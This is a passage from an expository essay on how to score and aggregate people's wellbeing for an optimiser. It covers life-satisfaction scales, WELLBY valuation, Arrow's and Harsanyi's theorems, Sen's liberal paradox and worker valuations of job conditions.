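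Few researchers have applied the method. Using data on about 20,000 Germans, Decancq and Dirk Neumann compared whom five measures placed in the worst-off tenth. The groups identified by lottery-based scores and equivalent incomes were more similar to each other than either was to the groups identified by income, an objective index or self-reported wellbeing. But a study of Russia between 1995 and 2005 found some substantial differences between lottery-based scores and equivalent incomes.

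### Fixed lists

An objective list can ignore preferences. In the simplest case, w(a, R) = w(a, R*) for any two preferences R and R*, so everyone with the same bundle gets the same score. The United Nations' Human Development Index scores countries in a similar way, by averaging their achievements in several areas. Applied to individuals, such an index would rank Dina above Eli because she has more money and equal health. It satisfies the rule that more of everything is better, which equivalent income can't do, but it violates the Deference Principle. If the list included quiet, an office at level 2 would raise Ben's score as much as Ana's.

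Someone also has to choose the weights. Adler and Decancq know of no ready-made theory for choosing them, either in philosophy or in the literature on capabilities (what people are able to do or be). The OECD's Better Life Index lets users choose the weights for its eleven attributes. This makes the judgement visible, but the scores reflect the user's preferences rather than those of the people whose lives the index describes.

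Governments sometimes avoid weights by publishing a dashboard of separate indicators. If half the people in a town are ill and half are poor, the dashboard looks the same whether all of the ill people are poor or none of them are. An optimiser also can't use a dashboard until someone decides how to trade one indicator against another.

### Life satisfaction and the price of a WELLBY

Asking people how their lives are going would be much simpler. The UK's statistics office asks, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", with answers from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY, one extra point on this scale for one year, at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) still refers officials to that guidance for the current value.

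The lower figure comes from the value the government already places on a year of good health. The upper one comes from the link between income and life satisfaction. Daniel Fujiwara found that life satisfaction rises by 1.25 points on a seven-point scale for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of income. Multiplying by 11/7 to convert this to an eleven-level scale gives 1.96, and dividing average earnings of £30,673 by 1.96 gives £15,649. (Multiplying by 10/6 instead, which matches the ends of the two scales, would give about £14,700.) The central value is halfway between the rounded lower and upper figures.

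Analysts estimate how much an event affects people by comparing the life satisfaction of people in different circumstances, rather than by asking them directly. Unemployment, for example, is associated with a drop of 0.46 points after accounting for lost income. At £13,000 a point, that amounts to £5,980 a year.

Adding up points on a wellbeing scale requires every point to be equally valuable, as the What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* (2020) makes explicit. A rise from 3 to 4 has to count as much as a rise from 8 to 9, and a point for Ana has to count as much as a point for Ben.

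Adler and Decancq argue that raw satisfaction scores fail as a preference-based measure even if each person always reports more satisfaction with circumstances they prefer. Suppose Anne, an optimist, and Bob, a pessimist, have the same preferences and agree that Bob's circumstances are better. Anne may still report the higher score. A hedonist can reply that if optimism makes Anne's life more pleasant, she is better off. But this reply works only if her optimism affects how she feels and not just which number she picks.

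### Whether people use the scale in the same way

In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) measured how people use rating scales by asking questions that should have the same answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. Questions about circles avoid a problem with an older method, which asks respondents to rate the lives of fictional people. Respondents may imagine missing details differently or feel more sympathy for some characters.

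The answers of 3,358 online workers differed mainly in how high they were overall and how much of the scale they covered. Suppose Ana reports her wellbeing exactly, while Ben reports 30 plus half of his true level. At a true level of 60, both answer 60. If a new policy raises both to 80, Ana answers 80 and Ben answers 70, so his gain looks half as large as hers. An optimiser that used these answers without adjusting them would spend too much on Ana.

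Correcting for such differences and for random error reduced the variance in reported wellbeing by more than half. The correction hardly changed how life satisfaction differed between demographic groups, but it changed several results for anxiety. The economists attribute this to people using the scale more similarly around 70, where most life satisfaction answers lie, than around the middle.

Asking people to rate shades of grey can't reveal habits they have only when rating their own lives. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three fifths of the differences in scale use come from habits that apply across topics, so their method would leave the rest uncorrected. With a realistic number of calibration questions, corrected scores for individuals are also biased and noisy, so the researchers correct averages and other group statistics instead. Group statistics may be enough for a finance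 ministry, but not for an app that has to compare Ana with Ben.

Some people also answer with only a few round numbers, such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that education, and to a lesser extent income, predicts this habit, and that ignoring it leads researchers to underestimate how much income raises life satisfaction. If Fujiwara's estimate has the same bias, the upper value for a WELLBY is too high, because the calculation divides earnings by the effect of income.

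### Whether averages can be compared at all

Even if everyone used the scale in the same way, we wouldn't know how far apart the answers are. Suppose everyone in one town is "pretty happy", while in another 60% are "very happy" and 40% are "not too happy". If "very happy" scores 2, "pretty happy" 1 and "not too happy" 0, the first town averages 1 and the second 1.2. Raising the score for "pretty happy" to 1.5 keeps the answers in the same order but puts the first town ahead, by 1.5 to 1.2.

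Bond and Lang (2018), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, turn this into a general objection. Researchers often assume that happiness in each group follows a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Stretching the top of the scale exponentially changes a group's average to exp(cμ + c²σ²/2), where c is the strength of the stretch, so a larger variance now raises the average. If one group has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1.5, the second has the higher average once c exceeds 0.8. At that point, happiness is still less skewed than American incomes. Unless the variances are equal, any ranking of two groups can be reversed by stretching one end of the scale, either the top or the bottom, far enough.

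Bond and Lang show that such changes can reverse nine well-known findings, including those on marriage, children and disability. Some reversals are easier than others. The finding that Americans didn't become happier as the country grew richer disappears when they stretch the bottom of the scale with a strength of 0.68, but the opposite finding becomes statistically significant at the 5% level only with a strength of 2.25. They also rejected the assumption that different groups report their happiness in the same way wherever the data allowed them to test it.

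Most replies accept the mathematics but dispute how much it matters. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues for asking how close the scale's steps are to equal, since small differences between them may not matter in practice. Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research*, argue that reversals require very uneven steps and that people seem to use roughly even ones.

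The most thorough test is Kaiser and Lepinteur's *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2026). They measure unevenness from 0, where all steps are equal, to 1, where a single step covers the whole scale. In their experiments, people's steps were only mildly uneven. They then re-analysed about 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. A plausible amount of unevenness could reverse the direction of about 25% of the results, and unlimited unevenness could reverse about 60%. Nearly all of the most statistically secure findings kept their direction.

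The relative sizes of effects changed much more easily. For example, the income needed to make up for unemployment varied substantially even with plausible steps. This is a serious problem for WELLBYs, because the £5,980 price for unemployment depends on that kind of comparison. The evidence is much stronger for using life satisfaction to find out whether unemployment is bad for people than for using it to set a precise exchange rate between unemployment and income.

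Researchers have proposed ways around the problem. People tend to answer faster when their feelings are far from the borderline between two answers, so response times give some information about where they are within a category. Medians don't change when someone stretches the scale, because the same person stays in the middle. But the median resident of the second town is "very happy", and an objective based on medians would ignore the 40% who are "not too happy". Bond told Purdue University's news service that several measures are better than one (Paul, 2019), but an optimiser would still need a rule for combining them.

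### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Information required | What it respects | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent income | What each person would trade for income, and a reference level for everything else | Each person's ranking of bundles | A different reference level can reverse who is worse off |
| Lottery-based score | Each person's choices between gambles, and two bundles that are equally good for everyone | Each person's ranking of bundles and of risks | People in identical circumstances can get different scores because one is more cautious |
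| Fixed list | Each person's circumstances, and a weight for each good | The rule that more of every good is better | People who want opposite things get the same score |
| Life satisfaction | Each person's answer to one question | Each person's own verdict on their life | Optimism and habits of answering change the score |

The choice between life satisfaction and equivalent income affects who gets help. Adler and Decancq cite a comparison in which people least satisfied with their lives spent more, were healthier and had nicer houses than those with the lowest equivalent incomes. A program that supported the lowest scorers would therefore favour different households under the two measures, even with perfect data on both.

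## Combining different people's wellbeing into one ranking

Every method of making people's scores comparable depends on a contestable choice, such as a reference level for health. Asking each person only which outcomes they prefer would be simpler, but the optimiser would then need a rule for combining the individual rankings into one. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no such rule can meet a handful of conditions that each look modest.

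### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting, the obvious rule to try, can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo must share one shift pattern. Ana ranks early shifts first, then late, then split. Ben's order is late, split, early, and Cleo's is split, early, late. Two of the three prefer early to late, two prefer late to split, and two prefer split to early. Every pattern loses to another, so there is no best pattern for an optimiser to find. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

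Arrow asked whether any other rule does better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their standard form:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of rankings that people might have.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the social ranking.
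4. Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two against each other.

With three or more options, no rule satisfies all five.

Independence is the condition that people most often want to drop. Borda counting, which is also used implicitly in training some AI models, violates it. With four options, each person gives 4 points to their favourite, 3 to the next, and so on. If one person ranks them ABCD and two rank them BACD, A gets 10 points and B gets 11. Now suppose the first person moves B to the bottom of their list. A still has 10 points but B has only 9, so A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B. The rule therefore rewards people for misreporting their preferences,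 an objection Borda reportedly answered by saying that his scheme was meant for honest people.

Another option is to give up unrestricted domain. Noise levels have a natural order, and Ana, Ben and Cleo each like a level less the further it is from their own best one. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of people with such preferences never produces a cycle. The winner is the median voter's best level, which here is 2, because Ana and Cleo both do best there. This result is clear but harsh on Ben, who gets 27 points less than he would at level 5, while Ana and Cleo each get 9 more. Majority voting doesn't take the size of his loss into account.

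### What rankings leave out

The economist Amartya Sen, in *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), traces Arrow's result to this lack of information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and a government could move some money from Peter to Paul. Paul is in favour and Peter is against. If Paul were rich and Peter poor, Paul would still favour the transfer and Peter would still oppose it. A rule based only on the pattern of preferences therefore has to treat the two cases alike.

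Sen points out that Arrow's conditions together prevent a rule from directly using information about who has more money, although the independence condition alone would allow it. The rule's ranking must be based only on which options each person prefers.

Sen proved that Arrow's result still holds if we know how strongly each person prefers one option to another but can't compare those strengths between people. It helps to know who is worse off than whom, even without knowing by how much. Leximin needs only that information, and it satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for comparable scores. The comparisons can also be incomplete. For example, we can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even if we can't put everyone's gains and losses on one exact scale.

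Asking people for grades instead of rankings is an easier way to add information. If people grade each option as good, acceptable or terrible, a rule can rank the options by their median grade. For an odd number of people, this rule meets versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to grades. But it works only if people mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If their standards can differ without limit, grades provide no more information than rankings, and an impossibility result similar to Arrow's applies.

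*Ethics without numbers* (Nebel, 2023) disputes Sen's diagnosis. Nebel's counterexample is a rule that sets a threshold for each person on that person's own ranking, then ranks outcomes by how many people are above their thresholds. A fixed order of people breaks ties. This rule is not a dictatorship, and it doesn't assume that Ana at her threshold is as well off as Ben at his. Similarly, saying that one object is hotter than boiling water and another is heavier than a kilogram doesn't compare heat with weight. Nebel's logic seems right, but in practice somebody must choose the thresholds, and a high one for Ana and a low one for Ben will give very different results from the reverse. That choice needs a justification, and it is hard to think of one that doesn't compare Ana's wellbeing with Ben's.

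### Four rules

Suppose then that everyone has a comparable score, w₁ for the first person and so on up to wₙ. The social welfare function still has to rank the lists. Four well-known rules give each list a value W, and a higher W is better:

- The utilitarian sum: W = w₁ + … + wₙ.
- A prioritarian sum: W = g(w₁) + … + g(wₙ), where g rises with wellbeing but ever more slowly, so that a point counts for less the better off its recipient is.
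- Maximin: W = the lowest of w₁, …, wₙ.
- The Nash product: W = w₁ × … × wₙ, from John Nash's theory of bargaining, in which each score is what a person gains over having no agreement.

Economists often choose g from the Atkinson family, g(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), with g(w) = log w at γ = 1. A higher γ gives more priority to the worse off. At γ = ½, g(w) = 2√w, which gives the same ranking as √w.

Suppose a health service can afford one of four programmes, which would leave Dina and Eli with these scores:

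| Programme | Dina | Eli | Sum | Sum of square roots | Lowest score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 49 | 50 | 8.0 | 1 | 49 |
| B | 9 | 36 | 45 | 9.0 | 9 | 324 |
| C | 16 | 21 | 37 | 8.6 | 16 | 336 |
| D | 17 | 17 | 34 | 8.2 | 17 | 289 |

The sum ranks programme A highest, the sum of square roots B, the product C and maximin D. The product is equivalent to another prioritarian sum, because it ranks lists in the same order as the sum of their logarithms. It ranks C above B because the logarithm gives more priority to Dina than the square root does. Maximin gives her the most priority, and favours a change that takes 4 points from Eli to give her 1.

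Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, a review of a book by Matthew Adler, sets out the principles that distinguish these rules. The Pigou-Dalton principle favours any lossless transfer of wellbeing from a better-off person to a worse-off one that narrows the gap between them. The utilitarian sum violates this principle because such a transfer leaves the total unchanged. Maximin ignores gains to anyone but the worst off, so it ranks scores of 1 and 3 no higher than 1 and 2. Leximin fixes this by comparing the next person up when the worst off are tied, but its ranking can change abruptly. It ranks 1 and 3 above 1 and 2, but lowering the 1 in the first pair by a millionth of a point reverses the ranking. Prioritarian sums avoid such abrupt changes, and their rankings don't depend on people whom the choice doesn't affect. These are good reasons to use them, provided we have a suitable scale.

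### What happens when the scale changes

Adding up Ana's and Ben's scores made 5 the best shared level. Now multiply all of Ben's scores by 3. His preferences stay the same, even between gambles, but the best shared level moves to 6.5. In general, if we multiply Ben's scores by k, the total is

10 − (s − 2)² + k × [10 − (s − 8)²],

and it is highest at s = (2 + 8k)/(1 + k). As k grows, the optimiser gives Ben ever more of what he wants.

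If noise really matters three times as much to Ben, 6.5 is the right answer for a utilitarian. If Ben just uses more of the scale when he answers questions, 6.5 is wrong, and asking people for their scores would give him a reason to exaggerate. Sen's idea of partial comparison helps when we know only that k is between ½ and 2. The best level is then between 4 and 6, because any level below 4 is worse than 4 and any level above 6 is worse than 6. The Pareto principle alone could rule out only levels below 2 and above 8.

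Tripling Ben's scores affects the other rules differently. Under maximin, it moves the best level slightly towards Ana, from 5 to about 4.9, because Ben now looks better off than she does at level 5. The Nash product's choice doesn't change, because tripling one person's scores triples every product. But its choice does depend on where each scale has its zero. Adding 20 to all of Ben's scores moves it to about 3.9, while the utilitarian choice stays at 5. The only rules that satisfy the Pareto principle and are unaffected by changes in both the unit and the zero of each person's scale are serial dictatorships, in which one person's interests decide, a second person's decide when the first is indifferent, and so on. Without such a dictatorship, changing the formula doesn't remove the need to compare people.

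Even when everyone's wellbeing is measured on the same scale, a prioritarian sum depends on where zero is set. If the sum adds square roots, a life worse than nothing has no score, because the square root of a negative number is undefined. Measuring from the worst level that anyone could reach under the available options avoids negative numbers, but Nebel shows that adding an option nobody would choose can then reverse the choice between two others. In the example, two people have equally miserable lives, and we can either raise both by 1 point or raise one of them by 3. Measured from where they are now, the square roots favour helping both, by 2 to 1.73. A third option would make both of them 100 points worse off. Measured from that new low, the scores are 101 and 101 if we help both, and 100 and 103 if we help one, so the square roots favour helping one, by 20.15 to 20.10.

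Adler favours the Atkinson family because doubling everyone's score never changes its ranking. This seems like a requirement of common sense, as it can't matter whether we measure wellbeing in large units or small ones. Nebel replies that it runs together two different things, which are halving the unit and making everyone twice as well off. The first should make no difference, but the second might. He suggests including a fixed amount of wellbeing, λ, in the formula itself, for example

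W = −e^(−w₁/λ) − … − e^(−wₙ/λ).

Halving the unit doubles the numbers for λ and for everyone's wellbeing, and the ranking stays the same. The formula also accepts negative scores. But a real change in everyone's wellbeing can alter the ranking. The rule prefers everyone having λ to half of them having λ/2 and the other half 2λ. If everyone's wellbeing in both distributions fell by half while λ stayed the same, the rule would prefer the unequal distribution. Someone also has to choose how much wellbeing λ represents, because the facts about people's lives don't determine it.

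### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Of all the rules, the utilitarian sum has the most famous argument in its favour. John Harsanyi published it in 1955. It has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences between lotteries are consistent in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.
2. The planner's preferences between lotteries are consistent in the same way.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner, and if everyone prefers one of them, so does the planner.

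Harsanyi concluded that the planner must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities, a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ.

By the third premise, an outcome's value to the planner depends only on the list of people's utilities in it. By the first premise, a coin toss between two outcomes gives each person a utility halfway between the utilities of those outcomes. By the second, the coin toss's value to the planner is halfway between the values of the two outcomes. So if one list of utilities is halfway between two others, its value to the planner must be halfway between theirs, and the same holds for any other fraction. Only a weighted sum of people's utilities, give or take a constant, has this property.

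Critics, including Sen and John Weymark, accept the theorem but deny that it supports utilitarianism. Harsanyi adds up numbers that represent people's choices between gambles, and these may not equal the wellbeing that utilitarians add up. Suppose everyone is cautious about gambling with their own wellbeing, so that each person's utility is the square root of their wellbeing. With equal weights, the sum of Dina's and Eli's utilities is then higher under programme B, which a prioritarian would also choose, whereas a utilitarian would choose A. The theorem therefore supports utilitarianism only if utilities derived from gambles measure wellbeing, and Adler and Fleurbaey disagree about whether they do.

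Weymark adds that Harsanyi wasn't justified in insisting on a sum, because we could represent the same preferences by e^u instead of u, which would turn the sum into a product. Nebel concludes almost the opposite, that utilitarians needn't care which arithmetic expresses the ranking of outcomes, since the ranking is the same either way. That answers the complaint about notation, but not the one about caution. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* records that Mongin, an economist and philosopher, also defended the theorem's utilitarian significance in a 2016 paper with Fleurbaey. They did so by relating it to notions of wellbeing that don't involve risk.

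The premises also don't require equal weights, and weights of 1 for Ana and 3 for Ben would put the shared level back at 6.5. The second premise is open to doubt too. Suppose Ana and Ben both want the only free Sunday, and the planner thinks it equally good for either to get it. The second premise then requires the planner to be indifferent between tossing a coin for it and giving it to Ana. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives Ben a fair chance. A defender can say that fairness is part of the outcome, so losing a toss differs from never having had a chance, but then the planner's list of outcomes has to include how each one came about.

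### Agreement for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's lotteries have known probabilities. When people disagree about the probabilities, his third premise becomes much less attractive, and Mongin proved in 1995 that the theorem doesn't extend to this case.

Suppose Ana and Ben share an office at noise level 5, where each scores 1, and their employer proposes a new layout. Ana would score 10 at level 2 and −26 at level 8, and Ben the reverse. Ana is 90% sure the layout will lower the noise to level 2, and otherwise expects level 8. Ben is 90% sure of level 8, and otherwise expects level 2. Each therefore expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−26) = 6.4 points, so both vote for the change. But whichever of them is right, one will score 10 and the other −26, so their total will fall from 2 to −16.

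Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls agreement for different reasons "spurious unanimity". He argues that the Pareto principle wrongly treats it like agreement for shared reasons. The obituary gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

The objection does not affect the Pareto principle for outcomes, because neither level 2 nor level 8 is better than level 5 for both Ana and Ben. It applies when we judge an uncertain plan by each person's own expectations. Laundering their preferences would help if the evidence settled what the layout will do. Getting them to agree on a probability, even a wrong one, would also be enough. Ana gains on average only if level 2 is more than 75% likely, and Ben only if it is less than 25% likely, so no shared estimate makes both of them want the change. An optimiser could therefore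 count unanimous support for a plan only when some shared set of beliefs would justify it. The drawback is that it would sometimes overrule adults who all consent to a risk and know that they disagree about it.

### Equalising what people have

Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, proved that a simple rule for reducing inequality conflicts with the Pareto principle as soon as two people have different tastes. Under this rule, if one person has more of everything than another, transferring some of the surplus to the person with less is an improvement. The rule might appeal to a planner who distrusts wellbeing scores, because it compares only what people have and requires no view about their feelings.

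Suppose two workers, Fay and Gus, rank bundles of pay (x) and free time (y). Fay ranks them by 2x + y and Gus by x + 2y. These numbers only express each worker's own ranking, so Fay's numbers can't be meaningfully compared with Gus's.

| Distribution | Fay's pay and time | Gus's pay and time | Fay's 2x + y | Gus's x + 2y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 14, 10 | 8, 8 | 38 | 24 |
| After moving 2 units of pay to Gus | 12, 10 | 10, 8 | 34 | 26 |
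| Bundles they find equally good | 17, 0 | 18, 4 | 34 | 26 |
| After moving 2 units of time to Fay | 17, 2 | 18, 2 | 36 | 22 |

Fay starts with more of both goods, so moving pay to Gus is an equalising transfer. Both workers are then indifferent between what they have and the bundles in the third row, so a planner who follows their preferences should be indifferent too. In the third row Gus has more of both goods, so moving free time to Fay is another equalising transfer. The planner has not made things worse at any step. Yet Fay and Gus both prefer their starting bundles to their final ones, so by the Pareto principle the final outcome is worse.

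The conflict doesn't require the workers to be indifferent between the second and third rows. If the third row were (17.5, 0) and (18.5, 4), both workers would strictly prefer it to the second row, and after the last transfer both would still be worse off than at the start. The example does require the total amounts of pay and free time to change between those rows, because Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that the two principles are compatible when two people divide a fixed total. With three or more people, the principles conflict even when the total is fixed. Giving one principle priority and using the other only where the first doesn't rank the options doesn't help, since the ranking still contains a cycle.

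The planner has to choose between the two principles only because people have different tastes. If everyone had the same tastes, the planner could satisfy both by applying the same prioritarian-style function to each person's bundle and adding up the results.

Fleurbaey and Trannoy propose a ranking that keeps Arrow's weak Pareto condition and brings in the concern for equality through a hypothetical division of goods and a tie-breaking rule. In their terms, one person dominates another if they have at least as much of every good and more of at least one. To score a distribution, they find the largest stock of goods, in fixed proportions, that a planner could divide efficiently and without domination, with nobody preferring their share of it to what they have in the distribution being scored. A larger stock means a better distribution, and if two distributions tie, the one with fewer cases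 of domination ranks higher.

If the stock contains equal amounts of pay and free time, the starting distribution scores about 16.7 units of each good and the other three score about 15.7. The ranking is no longer circular, but the first transfer now counts as a loss. This is defensible, because the transfer takes pay from the worker who cares more about it. But, as Fleurbaey and Trannoy acknowledge, it means giving up the idea that narrowing a gap in what people have is always good. The ranking also depends on the proportions in the imaginary stock, much as equivalent income depends on a reference level.

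They would still compare bundles directly in some cases, such as when nobody has reliable information about people's preferences or when using that information would be wrong. For example, a black market in kidneys shows how much money poor people would accept for one, but few of us would want a planner to use that price as a guide to welfare.

### Preferences about how others live

People also have preferences about one another's lives. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that such preferences can make the Pareto principle conflict with even minimal personal freedom. His definition of minimal freedom required only that at least two people each have the final say on one private matter, such as whether to sleep on their back or belly.

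His example, which Econlib retells, involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let a libertine enjoy it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, would rather read it himself than have nobody read it, and so ranks nobody reading it last.

1. Whether the prude reads the book is his own business, so nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it.
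2. Whether the libertine reads it is the libertine's business, so the libertine reading it ranks above nobody reading it.
3. Both men prefer the prude reading it to the libertine reading it, so by the Pareto principle that ranks higher too.

The result is a cycle. Unlike Arrow's problem, it doesn't come from a lack of information. Perfectly comparable scores wouldn't remove it, because the argument doesn't rely on comparing one man's gains with the other's. Mapping Ignorance reports a later proof by Hun Chung that the conflict can survive even when people describe the same events differently, a condition some had hoped would soften it.

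Each escape has a price:

| Escape | What happens to the book | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that nobody has such preferences | The case never arises | A rule that works for people as they are |
| Ignore preferences about other people's private lives | The libertine reads it | The Pareto principle for everything people want |
| Let people waive their rights | The prude reads it | An unconditional say over one's own life |
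| Let rights remove options before any ranking | The libertine reads it | Any guarantee against results that everyone likes less |
| Accept the cycle | No option is best | A ranking that an optimiser can use |

Christian List's *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* finds a version of the paradox in Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, and argues that the first escape, restricting people's preferences, is not easy in that theory.

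Allan Gibbard proposed letting people waive their rights. If the prude insists on not reading the book, the libertine will read it, which the prude likes even less. The prude therefore has a reason to give up his right and read it himself. This preserves the Pareto principle, but the prude ends up reading a book he hates to keep it from someone who would enjoy it. Nozick instead treats rights as limits on the options, which gives each man control of his own reading. The libertine then reads the book, although both men would rather the prude read it.

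The most natural choice for a wellbeing objective is to ignore preferences about other people's lives. If each person's attribute bundle contains only facts about their own life, the prude's score can't fall merely because the libertine is reading. But the survey by Benjamin and colleagues found that parents care a great deal about their children's health. Under a strict version of the rule, a child's recovery would raise the child's score, but would raise the parents' scores only through its effects on their own health, mood and time. A looser version would have to count a parent's hope that a child recovers and ignore the prude's hope that the libertine stops reading, although both are preferences about someone else's life.

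## Objectives for work when workers differ

An employer that wants its rosters to be good for its staff needs a score for each worker's wellbeing and a rule for combining the scores. The score is unusually hard to define for work. In the simplest economic model, a worker's wellbeing is u(c) − d(h), where u(c) is the benefit of what they consume and d(h) is the burden of working h hours. Work in this model is only a burden that people bear for income, so an optimiser with this objective would cut everyone's hours to zero as soon as it could supply the income another way.

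A job can provide structure, company, skill and standing as well as pay, in proportions that vary from person to person. A widower may keep a part-time job in a shop mainly for the conversation, while the student at the next till is there only for the money. *Non-Wage Amenities* (Mas, 2025) counts every feature of a job apart from direct pay as an amenity. Some amenities, such as interesting tasks, are good in themselves, while others, such as protective equipment, only make the work less unpleasant. An objective needs all of them in the attribute bundle to distinguish the widower from the student.

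### What workers would give up for better conditions

Wages are rarely a good guide to how strongly workers dislike conditions such as irregular shifts, although in theory employers should have to pay more to fill jobs with those conditions. Mas and Pallais (2017) found in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* that Americans whose schedules changed from week to week earned about 8% less than otherwise similar workers, and that those with a formal arrangement to work from home earned about 10% more. Workers with scarce skills tend to get both good pay and good conditions, so an optimiser that inferred preferences from these wages would conclude that people dislike working from home.

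Mas and Pallais instead built an experiment into the hiring process for a national call centre. About 7,000 applicants chose between two jobs. In most cases one was a standard office job, Monday to Friday from 9 to 5, and the other was a randomly chosen alternative, such as the same job done from home. The pay gap between the jobs varied at random, by up to $5 an hour in either direction. If half of the applicants choose to work from home when it pays $1.33 an hour less, the median applicant values it at $1.33 an hour. Mas and Pallais also corrected for applicants who hadn't read the descriptions carefully.

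| Condition | Value per hour, lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting one's own schedule | −$0.82 | $0.48 | $1.79 |
| Choosing how many hours to work, up to 40 | −$1.58 | −$0.22 | $1.14 |
| Working from home | $0.20 | $1.33 | $2.45 |
| Avoiding a schedule set by the employer at short notice | $1.63 | $3.41 | $5.20 |

The average wage offered was about $17, so the typical applicant would have given up 20% of it to avoid the employer's schedule. Nearly 40% would have refused such a schedule even for 25% more pay, mostly because they disliked working evenings and weekends rather than because of the unpredictability.

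The quartiles come from a smooth curve fitted to the choices, so they obscure how unevenly applicants valued setting their own schedule (the first row). About 60% placed no value on it, while the top quarter would have given up at least 10% of their pay for it. Some people preferred less control. When Mas and Pallais asked a separate group of online workers to explain this, those who chose fixed hours typically said they liked having someone else set the schedule and worried that they would struggle to make themselves work enough.

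The experiment also measured the burden of working itself. The average applicant found a 20-hour job at $16 an hour, which pays $320 a week, as good as a 40-hour job at $10 an hour, which pays $400. They were therefore willing to work the extra 20 hours for only $4 an hour. To go from 40 to 50 hours, they required about $20 for each extra hour. An objective that assigned every hour of work the same burden would be badly wrong for most of these people, even before allowing for differences between them.

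Mas and Pallais found very similar values among job applicants, who have a reason to hide demands that might put an employer off, and respondents to a national survey, whose answers no employer would see.

Maestas, Mullen and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States*, covered more conditions. They asked 1,815 American workers to choose between two hypothetical jobs, ten times each. If a condition has weight β in these choices and the logarithm of the wage has weight δ, a worker would give up a share 1 − e^(−β/δ) of their pay to get the condition. On average, workers would give up 16% for ten days of paid leave, 15% for moderate instead of heavy physical activity, 9% to set their own schedule and 4% to be able to work from home. They would give up 56% to move from the worst of all the conditions to the best, and would need their pay to more than double to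 move the other way.

Workers aged 62 and over would give up 74% of their pay for the best conditions, compared with 48% for those aged 25 to 34. Some of this gap is presumably due to poorer health rather than different tastes. Maestas and colleagues also found that people who already had a given condition valued it more than people who didn't, which suggests that workers sort themselves into jobs that suit them. An employer that gave everyone the average conditions would undo some of that sorting.

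Working conditions also impose costs on employers. *Bridging Employment for Older Workers and the Role of Flexible Scheduling Arrangements* (Powell and Wenger, 2023) reports that firms would pay 19% more in wages to avoid letting workers choose between fixed schedules, and 62% more to avoid complete flexibility. These figures come from different samples, so the comparison is rough, but few workers seem to value flexibility enough to cover that cost.

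Mas illustrates the standard model of this trade-off with an office chair. The firm buys the more comfortable chair if a representative worker would give up the extra $200 it costs. Now suppose one of two colleagues values the better chair at $500 and the other at nothing. Their average is $250, so a firm that treats them alike buys two chairs and gains $100 overall. A firm that asks each of them buys only one and gains $300.

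Monetary values have the same problem as equivalent income, because they depend on how much people already have. The poorer of two workers may accept night shifts for less pay simply because they need the money more.

### Jobs, careers and callings

The same working conditions can mean different things to different people. In *Jobs, Careers, And Callings*, Wrzesniewski, McCauley and colleagues (1997) asked 196 employees at two workplaces how they saw their work. People with a "job" orientation work mainly for the money, people with a "career" orientation work for advancement, and people with a "calling" find the work fulfilling and socially useful. Most respondents clearly fitted one of these descriptions, and their occupations didn't explain which.

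The World Database of Happiness, in *Study Wrzesniewski et al. (1997)*, lists figures for 135 workers. Of these, 44 saw their work as a job, 43 as a career and 48 as a calling, and their average life satisfaction was 4.5, 4.7 and 5.5 respectively. Even among 24 administrative assistants with similar duties at a college, 9 saw their work as a job, 7 as a career and 8 as a calling.

It does not follow that an employer should turn everyone's work into a calling, because contented people may be more likely to find their work fulfilling in the first place. Someone who works for the money may also have a good life outside the office, and would probably benefit more from leaving at four than from a mission statement and a mentoring scheme.

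### Whether interesting work suits everyone

The best-known attempt to score jobs by their content is the job characteristics model, which the psychologists Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham developed in the 1970s. It rates a job from 1 to 7 on five features: the variety of skills it uses, whether the worker completes a whole piece of work, how much the work matters to other people, autonomy, and feedback from the work itself. The overall score is

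(variety + wholeness + significance)/3 × autonomy × feedback.

A job that rates 4 on all five features scores 64. If its autonomy falls to 1, the score falls to 16. Jobs with high scores are called "enriched". Fried and Ferris (1987) reviewed nearly 200 studies in *The Validity of the Job Characteristics Model* and found that the five features were related to both how workers feel and how they behave.

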